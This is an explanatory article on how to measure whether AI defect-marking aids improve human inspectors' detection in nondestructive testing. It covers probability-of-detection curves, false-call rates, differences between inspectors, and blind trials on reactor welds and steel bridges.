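# Measuring whether AI assistance improves human inspectors' detection of defects

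## What inspectors do and what it means for AI to help them

Nondestructive testing (NDT) means examining a part for flaws without damaging it. Inspectors do it by eye or with ultrasound, X-rays, eddy currents (electric currents that a coil creates in metal) and similar methods. They use it on welds, aircraft, bridges, reactors and manufactured goods. Many engineers call it nondestructive evaluation or examination (NDE).

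AI systems can now read much of what these methods record, and some mark, screen or describe images that an inspector would otherwise go through alone. Developers usually report a system's accuracy on a set of test images. This accuracy doesn't show whether inspectors find more defects with the system, since they can overrule a correct mark, accept a wrong one, or search less carefully where the system marks nothing.

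### Four miles of ultrasonic data

One example of inspectors' work is checking the lid of a pressurized water reactor, where welds hold 60 to 80 metal tubes in the thick steel. While the reactor is offline for maintenance, a probe travels over the inside of each tube, sends high-frequency sound into the metal and records the echoes for an analyst to read. According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), a magazine article from the Electric Power Research Institute, one lid produces four miles of data, of which perhaps a quarter inch, or about one part in a million, deserves a closer look. The article cites an estimate of 90 minutes of reading per tube, which comes to 90 to 120 hours for the whole lid, and analysts work through it in shifts around the clock. Iikka Virkkunen, whose company Trueflaw sells AI for this job, says in ASNT's *Machine Learning Is Here Now to Make the Inspector's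 Life Easier* that such work is tedious, and stressful because one missed flaw could be devastating.

Reading the data is only part of an inspection. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, breaks the job into tasks. In an encoded examination, a motorized drive moves the probe and logs its position, so analysts can study the data later. In a manual examination, the inspector moves the probe by hand and interprets the signal as it appears, which usually leaves no full record for software to read.

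Technicians start by acquiring the data. They calibrate the probes, mount the drive and scan a short length to check quality before they scan the rest. An analyst then confirms that the scan covered the required volume, because even a skilled reader can't find a crack in the data if the sound never reached it.

Next the analyst looks for indications, which are signals or visible marks that may come from a defect. The screen shows linked views of a weld from above, from the side, and as an unrolled strip of pipe wall, along with the raw trace of echo strength against time. The analyst can reduce clutter by setting gates, which hide everything outside a chosen range of echo strength or arrival time, but a badly set gate can also hide a flaw.

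After finding an indication, the analyst has to interpret it. Metal edges and weld contours also send back echoes, so the main decision is whether the indication is a flaw or harmless geometry. The analyst then sizes the indication with on-screen cursors and fills in the report, copying locations and dimensions onto forms and noting harmless indications for the next examiner.

Two American failures show why it is useful to distinguish these steps. At the Shearon Harris plant in 2012, analysts missed a 0.26-inch indication that a review of the same data found a year later. At Palisades, analysts relied for years on earlier reports that attributed a signal to geometry. The signal came from a crack, which grew over 12 years until the plant found a leak in 2018. An aid that marks suspicious regions might well have helped at Shearon Harris, but at Palisades it would have marked a signal that analysts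 already knew about and had wrongly attributed to geometry.

AI can help with any of these steps. Robots already do much of the scanning in aerospace, and EPRI is developing software that measures flaw length in some reactor components. Most of the aids discussed below help with finding indications.

### Hits, misses and false calls

An inspector's decision about a weld has four possible outcomes. The table shows them with invented figures for 1,000 welds, 20 of which contain a defect. The inspector detects 90% of the defects and wrongly reports 5% of the sound welds.

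| | Defect present | No defect present |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector reports a defect** | Hit: 18 | False call: 49 |
| **Inspector reports nothing** | Miss: 2 | Correct rejection: 931 |

Prevalence, the share of inspected items that contain a defect, strongly affects how likely a report is to be right. Here it is 2%, and only 18 of the 67 reports in the table, or 27%, concern a real defect. If the same inspector had the same two error rates on a test set in which half the welds were defective, 95% of the reports would be right. The error rates may also change. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software that marks medical images, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) warns that adding abnormal cases to a trial will likely change how image readers perform.

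Prevalence also depends on what counts as an item. If one tube is cracked in a reactor lid with 80 tubes, prevalence is 1.25% by tube and a tiny fraction of that by inch of data. The problem is worse for false-call rates. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) did not count correct rejections when they graded a commercial program on weld scans in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, because a program that draws boxes around suspected flaws does not divide the rest of the weld into countable pieces. Two studies can report very different false-call rates for similar performance, depending on whether they count by weld, by inch or by mark.

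The detection rates in this section also combine defects of all sizes. Specialists usually plot the probability of detection against flaw size, because detecting 90% of large cracks is a much weaker result than detecting 90% of small ones.

### Four ways of assisting

In the most cautious arrangement, which the FDA calls second-reader use, the inspector reads everything first and the AI shows its marks afterwards. Suppose an inspector alone finds 80% of defects, the AI marks 90% of those the inspector missed, and the inspector accepts half of these marks. The detection rate then rises to 89% (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.89). It cannot fall if the inspector withdraws no correct findings and reads as carefully as before.

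Both provisos may not hold. *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), guidance from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) that covers nuclear plants, cautions that the AI's results may sway the analyst even where the two analyses are supposed to be independent. The 90% is also generous, because an AI that finds 90% of all defects may find far fewer of the ones a person overlooks if faint signals are hard for both.

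The marks can instead be shown from the start or be available at any time during the reading, which the FDA calls concurrent use. The inspector still goes through all the data. A simple sum can't predict the result here, because the marks change how the inspector searches. They may draw attention to a crack the inspector would have missed. They may also encourage automation bias, which means relying on an automated cue instead of one's own searching and checking.

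Screening goes further, in that the inspector only has to look at what the AI has flagged. In EPRI's field trials on reactor lids, the software flagged about 3% of the data. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) describes the same division of labor as common in image-based inspection, with an algorithm picking out regions of interest and a person making the final decision. The Ringhals plant in Sweden adopted a form of screening in 2025, although its analysts kept access to the full data.

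When an AI screens for an inspector who looks only at flagged regions, the pair cannot detect more defects than the AI flags. If the AI flags 95% of defects and the inspector correctly reports 95% of the flagged ones, the pair detects 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. An inspector who used to find 92% by reading everything would do slightly worse with this aid, even though both rates are above 92%. For this reason, ENIQ assigns responsibility for the unflagged areas to the model and wants its ability to detect and locate flaws qualified accordingly.

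Some proposals also let AI make part of the decision in the inspector's place. *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for carbon-fibre aircraft parts that accepts the result wherever two AI models agree and sends the inspector only the regions where they disagree.

The newest kind of aid describes the image in words. A detector draws a box, but somebody still has to say what is in it. Vision-language models (VLMs), which answer in text when given images and text, could do some of that. In *An Integrated Vision-and-Language Pretraining (VLP) and Visual Question Answering (VQA) model*, Dizaji and Azari (2026) of the US Federal Highway Administration trained a system to write captions for scans. They plan to let inspectors ask it questions such as "Is there a crack?", but concede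 that its accuracy is low. They also scored it with BLEU, which measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with an expert's. BLEU is a poor measure of a caption's usefulness to an inspector, since "crack at the left edge" and "crack at the right edge" share nearly all their words.

Image resolution is another difficulty. Most VLMs shrink an image to 224 or 336 pixels a side, according to *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026), and small surface defects can vanish as a result. For wind turbine blades, the paper proposes using a separate detector to find the defects and pass their positions as text to a language model, which writes the diagnosis. The language model can make the report clearer, but it can't detect a defect that the detector missed.

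### Two questions that can have different answers

A study of any of these aids can compare three conditions: unaided (the inspector without AI), aided (the inspector with AI) and AI alone (the AI without an inspector). Comparing aided with unaided shows whether the tool helps inspectors, and comparing aided with AI alone shows whether the inspector adds anything to the tool.

Suppose that on the same set of welds the unaided inspector detects 70% of defects, the aided inspector 80% and the AI alone 90%. The AI has improved the inspector's detection rate by ten percentage points, but it also correctly flagged at least 10% of the defects that the aided inspector then failed to report. A study that compared only the aided and unaided inspector would show the improvement but miss these lost warnings.

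Studies of people working with AI usually find that they do better than people alone, but worse than whichever is better, the person or the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. It found that the first gap was 0.53 and the second 0.35 in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same researchers, found gaps of 0.64 and 0.23. It mostly covered older kinds of AI, which are more like defect detectors.

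These averages are a reason to measure all three conditions, but they are a weak basis for predicting results in a weld shop. Results varied enormously between experiments, and few of the experiments were related to inspection. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis came with a measurement of the AI alone.

Which comparison matters more depends on the decision. Nuclear regulators currently support uses that keep analysts involved, so a reactor operator mostly needs to know whether analysts perform better with AI than without it. Anyone who proposes to remove the analyst needs to know how the AI performs alone, including how many false calls it makes.

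The unaided condition also needs defining, because some inspections already use two analysts. At one vendor that Sanquist and Harrison interviewed, two analysts routinely read the same data without seeing each other's results. Neither Shearon Harris nor Palisades had such an independent review. If a plant could pay for either a second analyst or an AI, the fair comparison for one analyst with AI is two analysts without it. The FDA accepts double reading as a possible control for second-reader devices.

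### When other measures move the opposite way

A higher detection rate can come with more false calls. The program that Elen and colleagues tested, made by Virkkunen's company, found 92.5% of the flaws in a set of weld mockups and missed three, but fewer than half of its marks pointed to a real flaw. A newer version found every flaw but made more false calls. An analyst who has to dismiss the extra marks may not consider the update an improvement, and may start dismissing correct marks too.

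False calls also reduce the time that an aid saves. For the wing cover of a midsize airliner, Tunukovic and colleagues estimate that reading a clean part takes around 40 minutes, and that defects or artefacts add an hour or more. Checking false marks takes up part of that extra time. Time savings can also overstate an aid's benefit, because an analyst who reads only the flagged 3% of a record will finish early even if there is a crack in the other 97%.

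An AI aid can help inspectors find more defects while making their size estimates worse. Aircraft rules allow delaminations (separated layers in a composite) of up to 60 to 500 square millimetres, depending on where they are. If an aid points out more delaminations but draws its boxes too small, an inspector who relies on the box to judge size could detect a delamination and still pass a part that should have failed.

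## How detection is measured: probability-of-detection curves and differences between inspectors

Suppose an inspector finds 6% of cracks 1 mm long, half of those 2 mm long and 94% of those 4 mm long. On a test set with 20 cracks of 1 mm, 20 of 2 mm and 60 of 4 mm, this inspector will find about 68% of them. On a set with 60 of 1 mm, 20 of 2 mm and 20 of 4 mm, the same inspector will find about 32%. A trial that gave inspectors one set without AI and a different set with it could show a large improvement caused entirely by the difference in crack sizes.

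According to the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), engineers first measured detection by dividing the number of cracks found by the number present, which gave one rate for all sizes. They then sorted cracks into size groups and calculated a rate for each, but narrow groups held too few cracks for a reliable rate, and wide groups mixed easy cracks with hard ones. To solve this, they assumed a smooth mathematical relation between crack size and the probability of detection, so that every crack in the test helps to estimate the whole curve.

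The main reference for producing a probability-of-detection (POD) curve is still the handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A, which a Department of Defense notice (2018) validated again. It describes a perfect inspection as one that finds every defect above a critical size and nothing below it. An inspection that reported every mark would be useless because it couldn't separate a dangerous crack from a scratch. Real POD curves rise gradually with defect size, in an S shape.

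### The hit/miss model

When a person reads a scan, the result for each defect is usually a yes or a no. The standard model for such data works with odds. If p is the probability that the inspector reports a defect of size a, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. The model makes the logarithm of the odds a straight line in the logarithm of size:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b0 + b1 ln a

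The left side, the log-odds, is 0 when p is 50% and about 2.2 (ln 9) when p is 90%. The slope b1 sets how steeply detection rises with defect size. With b1 = 4, doubling the size multiplies the odds by 2⁴, or 16. The inspector described above follows this curve, with odds of 1 to 16 at 1 mm, even odds at 2 mm and 16 to 1 at 4 mm.

The size that the inspector detects half the time, a50, comes from setting the left side to zero, which gives a50 = e^(−b0/b1). For a90, the size detected 90% of the time, the left side is ln 9, and the equation solves to

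a90 = a50 × 9^(1/b1)

With a50 = 2 mm and b1 = 4, 9^(1/4) is 1.73 and a90 is about 3.46 mm.

In a real trial b0 and b1 are unknown, so software estimates them by maximum likelihood, choosing the pair that makes the observed hits and misses most probable. Other pairs fit the data nearly as well, so the handbook's method draws a curve for every pair whose fit is not significantly worse and takes the lower edge of these curves. The size at which this edge reaches 90% is a90/95. In 95 of 100 similar trials it would be larger than the true a90, whereas the plain estimate of a90 is too small about half the time.

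Engineers like a90/95 because it is conservative, but it is not well suited to measuring the effect of an AI aid. It shrinks as the number of cracks in the trial grows, so an aided condition with more cracks would look better even if the aid did nothing. It also depends on the analyst's choices. In one of the handbook's examples, the same hits and misses give an a90/95 of 0.197 inches with plain size and 0.211 inches with the logarithm of size. The Department of Defense warns against trying several versions of the model to find the smallest value. In an AI trial, the analyst should choose the version before seeing which one favors the aid.

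### The signal-response model

Ultrasonic and eddy-current instruments give the strength of a signal as well as a yes or no. Meyer, Lareau and colleagues (2014), in *Review of Literature for Model Assisted Probability of Detection*, set out the usual model, in which the logarithm of the signal rises in a straight line with the logarithm of size, plus random scatter:

ln(signal) = c0 + c1 ln a + scatter

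The inspection counts a defect as found when the signal exceeds a threshold T. If the scatter follows a bell curve with standard deviation δ, the probability of detection is

POD(a) = Φ((ln a − μ)/σ), where μ = (ln T − c0)/c1 and σ = δ/c1

Here Φ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given point, and a50 is e^μ. If the signal grows in proportion to crack size, so that c1 = 1, halving the threshold halves both a50 and a90. A lower threshold also produces more false calls, because metal without cracks sends back signals too. In the handbook's worked example, 11% of the background noise exceeds the chosen threshold.

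Signal strength gives more information than a yes or no, so a trial needs fewer defects. The handbook's minimum is 40, compared with 60 for hit/miss data. NASA also has a procedure for qualifying an individual inspector on signal data with fewer specimens than the usual 29. Analysts can recalculate the curve for any other threshold without repeating the inspections. But signal data must meet stricter conditions. The relation between signal strength and defect size must be a straight line, the scatter must be about equal at all sizes and follow a bell curve, and the readings must be independent of each other.

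Bato, Hor and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental and numerical methodology to obtain the probability of detection*, used this approach at Airbus. Seven inspectors each moved eddy-current probes by hand over 70 titanium samples, which gave 490 readings. Any signal above 10% of the screen height counted as a crack, so the inspectors influenced the result through how they calibrated the device and moved the probe, not by judging the signals.

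An analyst who judges whether an echo in a weld scan is a crack or harmless geometry does not apply a fixed rule to a measured signal, so the results are hits and misses. An AI model often gives each region a confidence score, which can take the place of the signal if it rises with defect size. A trial could then produce a signal-response curve for the AI alone and hit/miss curves for the unaided and aided inspectors. Converting the AI's scores to hits and misses, using the same threshold that decides which marks the inspectors see, makes the three curves easier to compare.

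### Twenty-nine hits in 29 trials

Some organizations only need to know whether an inspector reaches a required probability of detection at one defect size. NASA requires 90% detection with 95% confidence for cracks in parts whose fracture could be catastrophic. In the common test, described in *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023), an inspector examines 29 flaws of the same nominal size, mixed with unflawed specimens, and has to find all 29.

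The number is 29 because an inspector who detects exactly 90% of such flaws has a probability of 0.9^29, or about 0.047, of finding 29 in a row. The probability is smaller for anyone with a lower detection rate. Here, 95% confidence means that an inspector at or below 90% has less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. With 28 flaws, the probability at a 90% detection rate is 0.052, just above the 5% limit.

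A pass is good evidence that the inspector's detection rate is above 90%, but the test is a poor way to measure improvement. An inspector with a true detection rate of 95% passes only 23% of the time, and one with a rate of 98% passes 56% of the time. If an AI aid raised an inspector's rate from 95% to 98%, it would eliminate more than half of the misses, yet the aided inspector would still fail the test nearly half the time. A failure without the aid followed by a pass with it could also easily be due to chance.

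The calculation also requires all 29 flaws to have the same chance of detection. NASA's first large study, which Rockwell published in 1973 for the Space Shuttle, did not meet this condition. It used 420 fatigue cracks in aluminum panels, but too few were of any one size, so the analysis grouped cracks of different sizes. For one eddy-current inspector, a single group ran from 0.017 to 0.178 inches deep. The deep cracks, which were easier to find, raised the group's detection rate, and the study credited the inspector with 90% detection at the shallow end. An AI developer who reports 90% detection "for cracks of 1 mm and above" makes the same mistake if most of the cracks were 5 mm.

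### False calls and ROC curves

Another problem with the 1973 study was that every specimen contained a crack, so nobody could calculate a false-call rate, and an inspector would not have been penalized for reporting cracks too freely. Current practice is to include unflawed sites, and the Department of Defense recommends at least three for each flawed one. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022), in *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation Probability of Detection Study*, consider that ratio burdensome and recommend at least 60 unflawed sites in a hit/miss study, with no false calls allowed.

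This check is loose, because an inspector whose true false-call rate is 2%, twice the guidebook's target of 1%, would still have a 30% chance of making no false calls at 60 sites. An aid that doubled the false-call rate from 1% to 2% could therefore go unnoticed in any one inspector's results.

Small changes in the false-call rate matter because inspectors can detect more defects by reporting more doubtful welds. Suppose an inspector who detects 80% of defects and makes false calls on 2% of sound welds starts reporting anything doubtful. If the inspector's impressions of sound and defective welds follow bell curves of equal width, raising the false-call rate to 10% also raises detection to about 95%, even though the inspector is no better at telling defective welds from sound ones. On 1,000 welds, 20 of them defective, the inspector finds about three more defects and makes about 78 more false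 calls.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-call rate as the threshold for reporting moves from strict to lenient. Inspectors who become more or less willing to report move along the curve, while an aid that helps them tell defects from harmless marks raises the curve, so that they detect more defects at the same false-call rate.

For this reason, a claim that AI raised detection means little unless the false-call rates with and without it are known. A mark on the screen may only make inspectors more willing to report. When AI works alone, the analyst can adjust its threshold until its false-call rate matches the inspectors' and then compare detection. The analyst can't set an inspector's threshold, but a trial can ask inspectors to rate their confidence in each indication. Counting only the confident reports gives one point on the ROC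 curve, and including the doubtful ones gives others.

The Department of Defense notes that ROC curves ignore prevalence and cannot account for defect size. An aid might therefore raise the curve by making large, obvious defects even more obvious. A trial can account for size by drawing separate ROC curves for different size ranges, or by comparing POD curves at one agreed false-call rate.

### Adding the inspector and the aid

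The models so far treat all inspectors as one. Koh and Meeker (2019), in *Quantile POD for nondestructive evaluation with hit–miss data*, start from the fact that detection varies with the operator and with the shape of the crack, even among cracks of the same size. One way to include the operator is to give each inspector a personal shift in log-odds, u. The shifts average zero over all inspectors and have standard deviation s. An aid then adds a further term, c, whenever the inspector uses it:

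ln(p/(1 − p)) = b0 + b1 ln a + u + c × (1 with the aid, 0 without)

An inspector with a positive u finds more defects than average at every size. Because b1 ln a is also on the log-odds scale, adding x to the log-odds divides the sizes a50 and a90 by e^(x/b1).

The table applies this to the earlier curve using invented values of a50 = 2 mm and b1 = 4 for the average inspector, s = 1, and an aid effect of +0.8.

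| Inspector | a90 | Share of 3 mm defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Average, unaided | 3.46 mm | 84% |
| Average, aided | 2.84 mm | 92% |
| One standard deviation below average, unaided | 4.45 mm | 65% |
| One standard deviation below average, aided | 3.64 mm | 81% |
| One standard deviation above average, unaided | 2.70 mm | 93% |

The aid halves the average inspector's misses at 3 mm, but the typical difference between two inspectors is larger than its effect. The shifts of two randomly chosen inspectors differ by more than 0.8, the size of the aid's effect, in 57% of cases. If a trial gives the aid to one of them and compares the two, the aided inspector will do worse 29% of the time, and testing them on thousands of defects would not change that.

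Meyer and colleagues discuss an argument that POD curves based on the average of several teams are not cautious enough, since some teams will do worse. The suggested alternative is a curve that 95% of teams would match or beat. In the example above, this curve has an a90 of about 5.2 mm, against 3.46 mm for the average inspector. An aid that helped only good inspectors would improve the average curve but not the 95% curve.

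*Contributions to the design and analysis of nondestructive evaluation experiments*, a thesis from Iowa State University, applies this kind of model to "Have Cracks, Will Travel", a large US Air Force study in which many inspectors examined the same cracks. Parker and colleagues chose a simpler method for NASA's guidebook because practicing engineers find it easier to follow. They fit a separate curve for each of at least ten inspectors and add a margin to the average a90/95. For ten inspectors, the margin is 1.324 standard deviations, which should cover 90% of the inspector population. In their simulated example, an average of 0.212 and a standard deviation of 0.032 give a result of 0.254.

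NASA includes the margin because it uses the result as a planning figure for inspectors it has never tested. The 1973 sizes, which NASA used for decades to design spacecraft, were supposed to cover 95% of inspectors. When Parker and colleagues reanalyzed the data with modern methods, they found that the sizes often covered half or fewer.

The model so far assumes that the aid helps every inspector equally. Suppose instead that it adds 1.6 for the inspector one standard deviation below average and nothing for the inspector one standard deviation above. The average benefit is still 0.8, but the weaker inspector's a90 falls from 4.45 to 2.98 mm while the stronger inspector's stays at 2.70 mm. A trial with only strong inspectors would show no benefit, and one with only weak inspectors would show twice the average benefit. The Department of Defense considers it unacceptable to test only the inspector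 known to be the most capable, and doing so in an AI trial could hide the benefit entirely. To represent these differences, the model gives each inspector a second personal shift that applies only when the aid is on.

The effect can also vary with defect size, in which case a single summary number may mislead. Suppose an aid adds 0.8 to the log-odds at 2 mm but flattens the slope from 4 to 2. This could happen if the AI marks faint defects well, but inspectors who rely on it overlook some larger ones that it leaves unmarked. The average inspector's a50 improves from 2 to 1.34 mm, but a90 worsens from 3.46 to 4.02 mm. The two curves cross at about 3 mm, so the aid improves detection below that size and reduces it above. An engineer responsible for 4 mm cracks should therefore refuse the aid, even though its developer could truthfully advertise the improved a50.

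False calls also need a model. Unflawed sites have no defect size, so the log-odds of a false call depend only on the inspector and the aid. If the aid adds 0.8 to these log-odds as well, a false-call rate of 5% rises to about 10.5%. An equal rise in log-odds at flawed and unflawed sites suggests that the aid has made inspectors more willing to report defects without helping them tell defects from harmless marks.

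### Model-assisted probability of detection

Cracked specimens are expensive to make, so model-assisted POD combines simulations of the inspection with a smaller number of real tests. Meyer and colleagues describe two main ways to do it. The transfer-function approach starts from a measured curve for a similar inspection and adjusts it for one difference between the two. Fatigue cracks, for example, are hard to grow in a complicated engine part, so one project measured the curve for machined notches and used simulation to estimate how it would differ for cracks. In the full model-assisted approach, engineers list everything that makes the signal vary, simulate the effects that physics explains well, and measure the rest.

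Human behavior is one of the things that need to be measured. Bato and colleagues watched inspectors and fed the variation in their probe angles and scanning steps into the simulation, which showed encouraging agreement with the experiment. They did not include the inspectors' experience or certification. Another project that Meyer and colleagues review treated the signal level at which an inspector notices a defect as a random quantity, which suits inspections where people mainly interpret recorded data. A cruder proposal multiplies the whole probability-of-detection curve by a constant below 1 to allow for human factors.

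Simulation could produce many realistic scans with defects of known sizes, and an analyst could run the AI on all of them to get its probability-of-detection curve without an inspector. But a physics simulation cannot predict whether an inspector will accept a correct mark from the AI, dismiss it, or stop searching after seeing it. Measuring the curve for inspectors using the AI therefore still requires tests with people, as does estimating any constant used to represent them.

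### When the model fails

**Detection does not always rise with size.** *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data*, an ASTM standard, limits its method to cases where detection depends on defect size. A crack's opening, direction or position may matter more than its length. In the 1973 study, crack volume would have been the best measure for dye-penetrant inspection, because more trapped dye makes a brighter mark, but nobody could measure the crack openings needed to calculate it. In the second virtual round robin, a blind trial covered in the next section, size did not predict detection.

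When detection appears to depend little on flaw size, the fitted slope b1 is close to zero, and any size calculated by dividing by b1 becomes huge or unstable. This can exaggerate the benefit of an aid. An aid that adds 0.8 to the log-odds of detection divides a90, the size detected 90% of the time, by 1.22 if b1 is 4, but by almost 5 if b1 is 0.5. A developer could then report that AI cut the detectable crack size by 80%, when it only raised detection of a typical crack from 50% to 69%. Errors in the measured sizes also tend to flatten the slope, so trials should measure every flaw independently. If size doesn't matter, it is more honest to report detection rates at a stated false-call rate, with and without the aid, for the same defects.

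Inspectors miss some large defects for reasons unrelated to size, such as skipping a stretch of data, but the basic model assumes that a large enough defect is almost certain to be found. Parker and colleagues suggest adding an upper limit below 100% to the curve in such cases. If the average inspector in the example overlooks 5% of defects regardless of size, a90 rises from 3.46 to 4.12 mm. If the limit is below 90%, a90 does not exist, although software that fits the basic model may still report one.

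An aid may help most here, by catching large cracks that a tired analyst scrolled past. The basic model has no term for such misses, so it reports the improvement as a change in detectable size. The model can also hide harm. If a screening AI fails to flag 5% of defects regardless of size, an inspector who sees only flagged regions finds at most 95% of defects at 8 mm, but the basic curve would still predict 99.6%. Trials of screening aids therefore need enough large defects to show where the curve levels off, even though large defects add little to the estimate of a50.

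Too few misses make the slope of a probability-of-detection curve hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on the range of flaw sizes where hits and misses overlap. Parker and colleagues recommend that about half of the flaws fall between the smallest flaw detected and the largest flaw missed, and that 30 to 50% of the results be misses. If inspectors detect every flaw above 3 mm and miss every flaw below it, the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, so the slope has no finite best value.

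An effective aid is likely to leave too few misses to fit a reliable curve. For example, unaided inspectors might miss 24 of 60 defects, which is enough to fit a curve, while the same inspectors miss only three with the aid. The aided curve then rests on three misses, and its a90/95 may be far off or impossible to calculate, so the aid could appear worse than it is. Adding smaller defects to the set helps, as does fitting both conditions in one model, provided the analyst checks that the two curves share a slope.

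It is a mistake to pool inspectors' results as if they were all independent. The Department of Defense gives the example of five people looking at the same apple from a barrel. If they agree that it is red, they know no more about the share of red apples in the barrel than one person would. Ten inspectors who each examine the same 60 defects produce 600 results, but those results cover only 60 defects, and each inspector's 60 results reflect that person's habits.

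Pooling different inspections makes the uncertainty look too small. In one of the handbook's examples, an analyst combined inspections of four different engine disks into one average curve, which described none of them. The a90 was 60 mils (thousandths of an inch). Treating the data as one inspection gave an a90/95 of 132 mils, while allowing for the differences between the four gave 788 mils.

In an AI trial, this error can make chance differences between inspectors look like an effect of the aid. Suppose ten inspectors use the aid and ten others don't, and s = 1 as before. The choice of inspectors alone then gives the difference between the groups a standard error of at least 0.45 in log-odds, however many defects they examine. An analyst who counts each group's 600 results as independent could calculate a standard error of about 0.12, and would then often find a statistically significant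 benefit or harm from an aid that has no effect. Testing the same inspectors with and without the aid removes their general skill from the comparison, though the result still depends on how much the aid's effect varies between inspectors.

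## Blind trials of inspectors and of algorithms, each working alone

The worked examples so far used invented differences between inspectors. Organizers measure the real differences with round robins, in which several teams examine the same specimens without knowing where the flaws are. These trials are rare, partly because the specimens have to travel from one team to the next. The nuclear industry has run several large ones, and researchers have more recently tested algorithms in a similar way.

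### Reactor welds

*Results of Blind Testing* (Meyer and Heasler, 2017) discusses three international programs. The earliest, the Program for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC), published results on stainless steel welds in the mid-1990s. The later two, PINC and PARENT, dealt mainly with dissimilar metal welds, which join parts made of different metals, such as a steel nozzle and a stainless steel pipe. These welds are hard to inspect because their coarse, irregular grains bend and scatter sound.

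The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and partners in four other countries set up the Program for the Inspection of Nickel Alloy Components (PINC) after leaks at several American reactors. *Results of the Program for the Inspection of Nickel Alloy Components* (Cumblidge, Doctor and colleagues, 2010) reports that 17 teams searched for cracks in blocks of pipe weld. Fifteen of the teams examined a full set of 27 flaws and found between 33% and 100% of them. If all fifteen had been equally good, their results would have ranged from roughly 57% to 87% by chance.

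The choice of technique explains much of the difference. Eddy-current probes on the cracked surface detected 88% of cracks 5 mm deep, while conventional ultrasound from the outside of the pipe detected 36%. But results also differed among teams using the same technique. Three teams used only phased-array ultrasound, which steers the sound beam electronically. They found 22, 17 and 14 of the 27 flaws, and made 0.6, 2.3 and 4.0 false calls per metre of weld. The best and worst of the three both used automated scanners and had formally qualified staff and procedures.

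The team that found the most flaws also made the fewest false calls, so the three teams differed in more than their willingness to report doubtful signals.

To compare false calls with detections on a continuous weld, Cumblidge and colleagues drew a margin of 10 mm around each flaw and counted a hit if a team's report overlapped it. Every report that overlapped no flaw was a false call. They divided the false calls by the length of sound weld, which gave a rate λ per metre, and then calculated the probability that at least one false call would land by chance on a stretch about as long as a flaw:

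false-call probability = 1 − e^(−λL)

L is the length of the stretch plus the average length of a false call, together about 0.1 m in this trial. Two false calls per metre therefore give a false-call probability of about 18%, which can be compared with a detection rate.

One ultrasonic team found 56% of the flaws, but its false-call probability was 51%. Its fitted detection rate was 52% for cracks 5 mm deep and 53% for cracks 15 mm deep. The team reported flaws in cracked metal about as often as in sound metal. A study that gave this team an AI aid and measured only detection, and not false calls, would start from a baseline that was mostly luck.

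PARENT, the follow-up, admitted only commercial inspection companies to its blind trial. Fourteen teams carried out 71 inspections with 23 procedures. On small-bore pipe welds, which the teams inspected from the outside, the fitted chance of detecting a crack 10 mm deep ranged from 23% to 97%. Two teams inspected these welds with both conventional and phased-array ultrasound:

| Chance of detecting a 10 mm deep crack | Conventional ultrasound | Phased-array ultrasound |
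|---|---|---|
| Team 108 | 81% | 84% |
| Team 126 | 23% | 33% |

Changing the technique made little difference to either team, but the gap between the teams was very large. That gap doesn't show that the people in team 108 were more skilled, because each team also brought its own probes and settings. A third team, whose phased-array procedure closely resembled team 126's, reached 89%. The main difference Meyer and Heasler could identify was that the third team scanned automatically and team 126 scanned by hand. They could not separate the effects of equipment from those of human factors and recommended more research.

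Their results also suggest a limit on how much any aid for reading scans could help. On large-bore welds, the best of five procedures applied from the outside detected only 28% of cracks 10 mm deep, whereas one procedure applied from the inside detected 94%. Some of the cracks that the outside teams missed may have left no readable trace in their data for software to mark.

### Bridges

The test blocks in both nuclear trials had smoother surfaces and easier access than welds in a working plant. At Purdue University, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce the discomforts of the job in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*. They hung short pieces of girder 25 feet above the ground to imitate a two-span highway bridge, added a wooden deck for shade and braces as obstructions, and sent inspectors up in a man-lift. Thirty inspectors from state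 and federal agencies and private firms searched 147 painted specimens for 70 cracks, taking just over four hours on average.

The best inspector found 60 cracks and the worst found 22. The average was 46, or 65% of the cracks. False calls ranged from 14 to 268 and averaged 90, so about two in three reports on this course were wrong. Campbell and colleagues counted entries such as "possible crack" as false calls when there was no crack, because a bridge owner would have to pay for a follow-up. As in PINC, inspectors who made more false calls did not tend to find more cracks.

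The probability-of-detection curve for all 30 inspectors gave an a50 of 1 inch and an a90 of 5.5 inches, slightly longer than the longest crack in the test. The results were too scattered to calculate the 95% limit. Three inspectors found longer cracks no more easily than short ones, and when the researchers left them out, a90 fell to 4.5 inches. In a comparison of inspectors with and without AI, dropping a few such participants from one condition could also lower a90 by an inch, even if the AI made no difference.

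Detection depended on more than crack length. No inspector found a 3¼-inch crack at the edge of a cover-plate weld, but 23 of the 30 found a half-inch crack at a rivet hole. The researchers had cut the rivet-hole cracks with an electrical-discharge wire and grown the others by repeated loading. The grown cracks were about 16 percentage points less likely to be detected than cut cracks of the same length. Cut cracks may be easier to see, although their location could also explain the difference.

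Each additional year of experience was associated with a slightly lower chance of detection. Inspectors who took longer did slightly better, and an extra hour went with a rise of about four percentage points. An AI aid that makes inspectors slow down could therefore raise detection even if its marks were useless.

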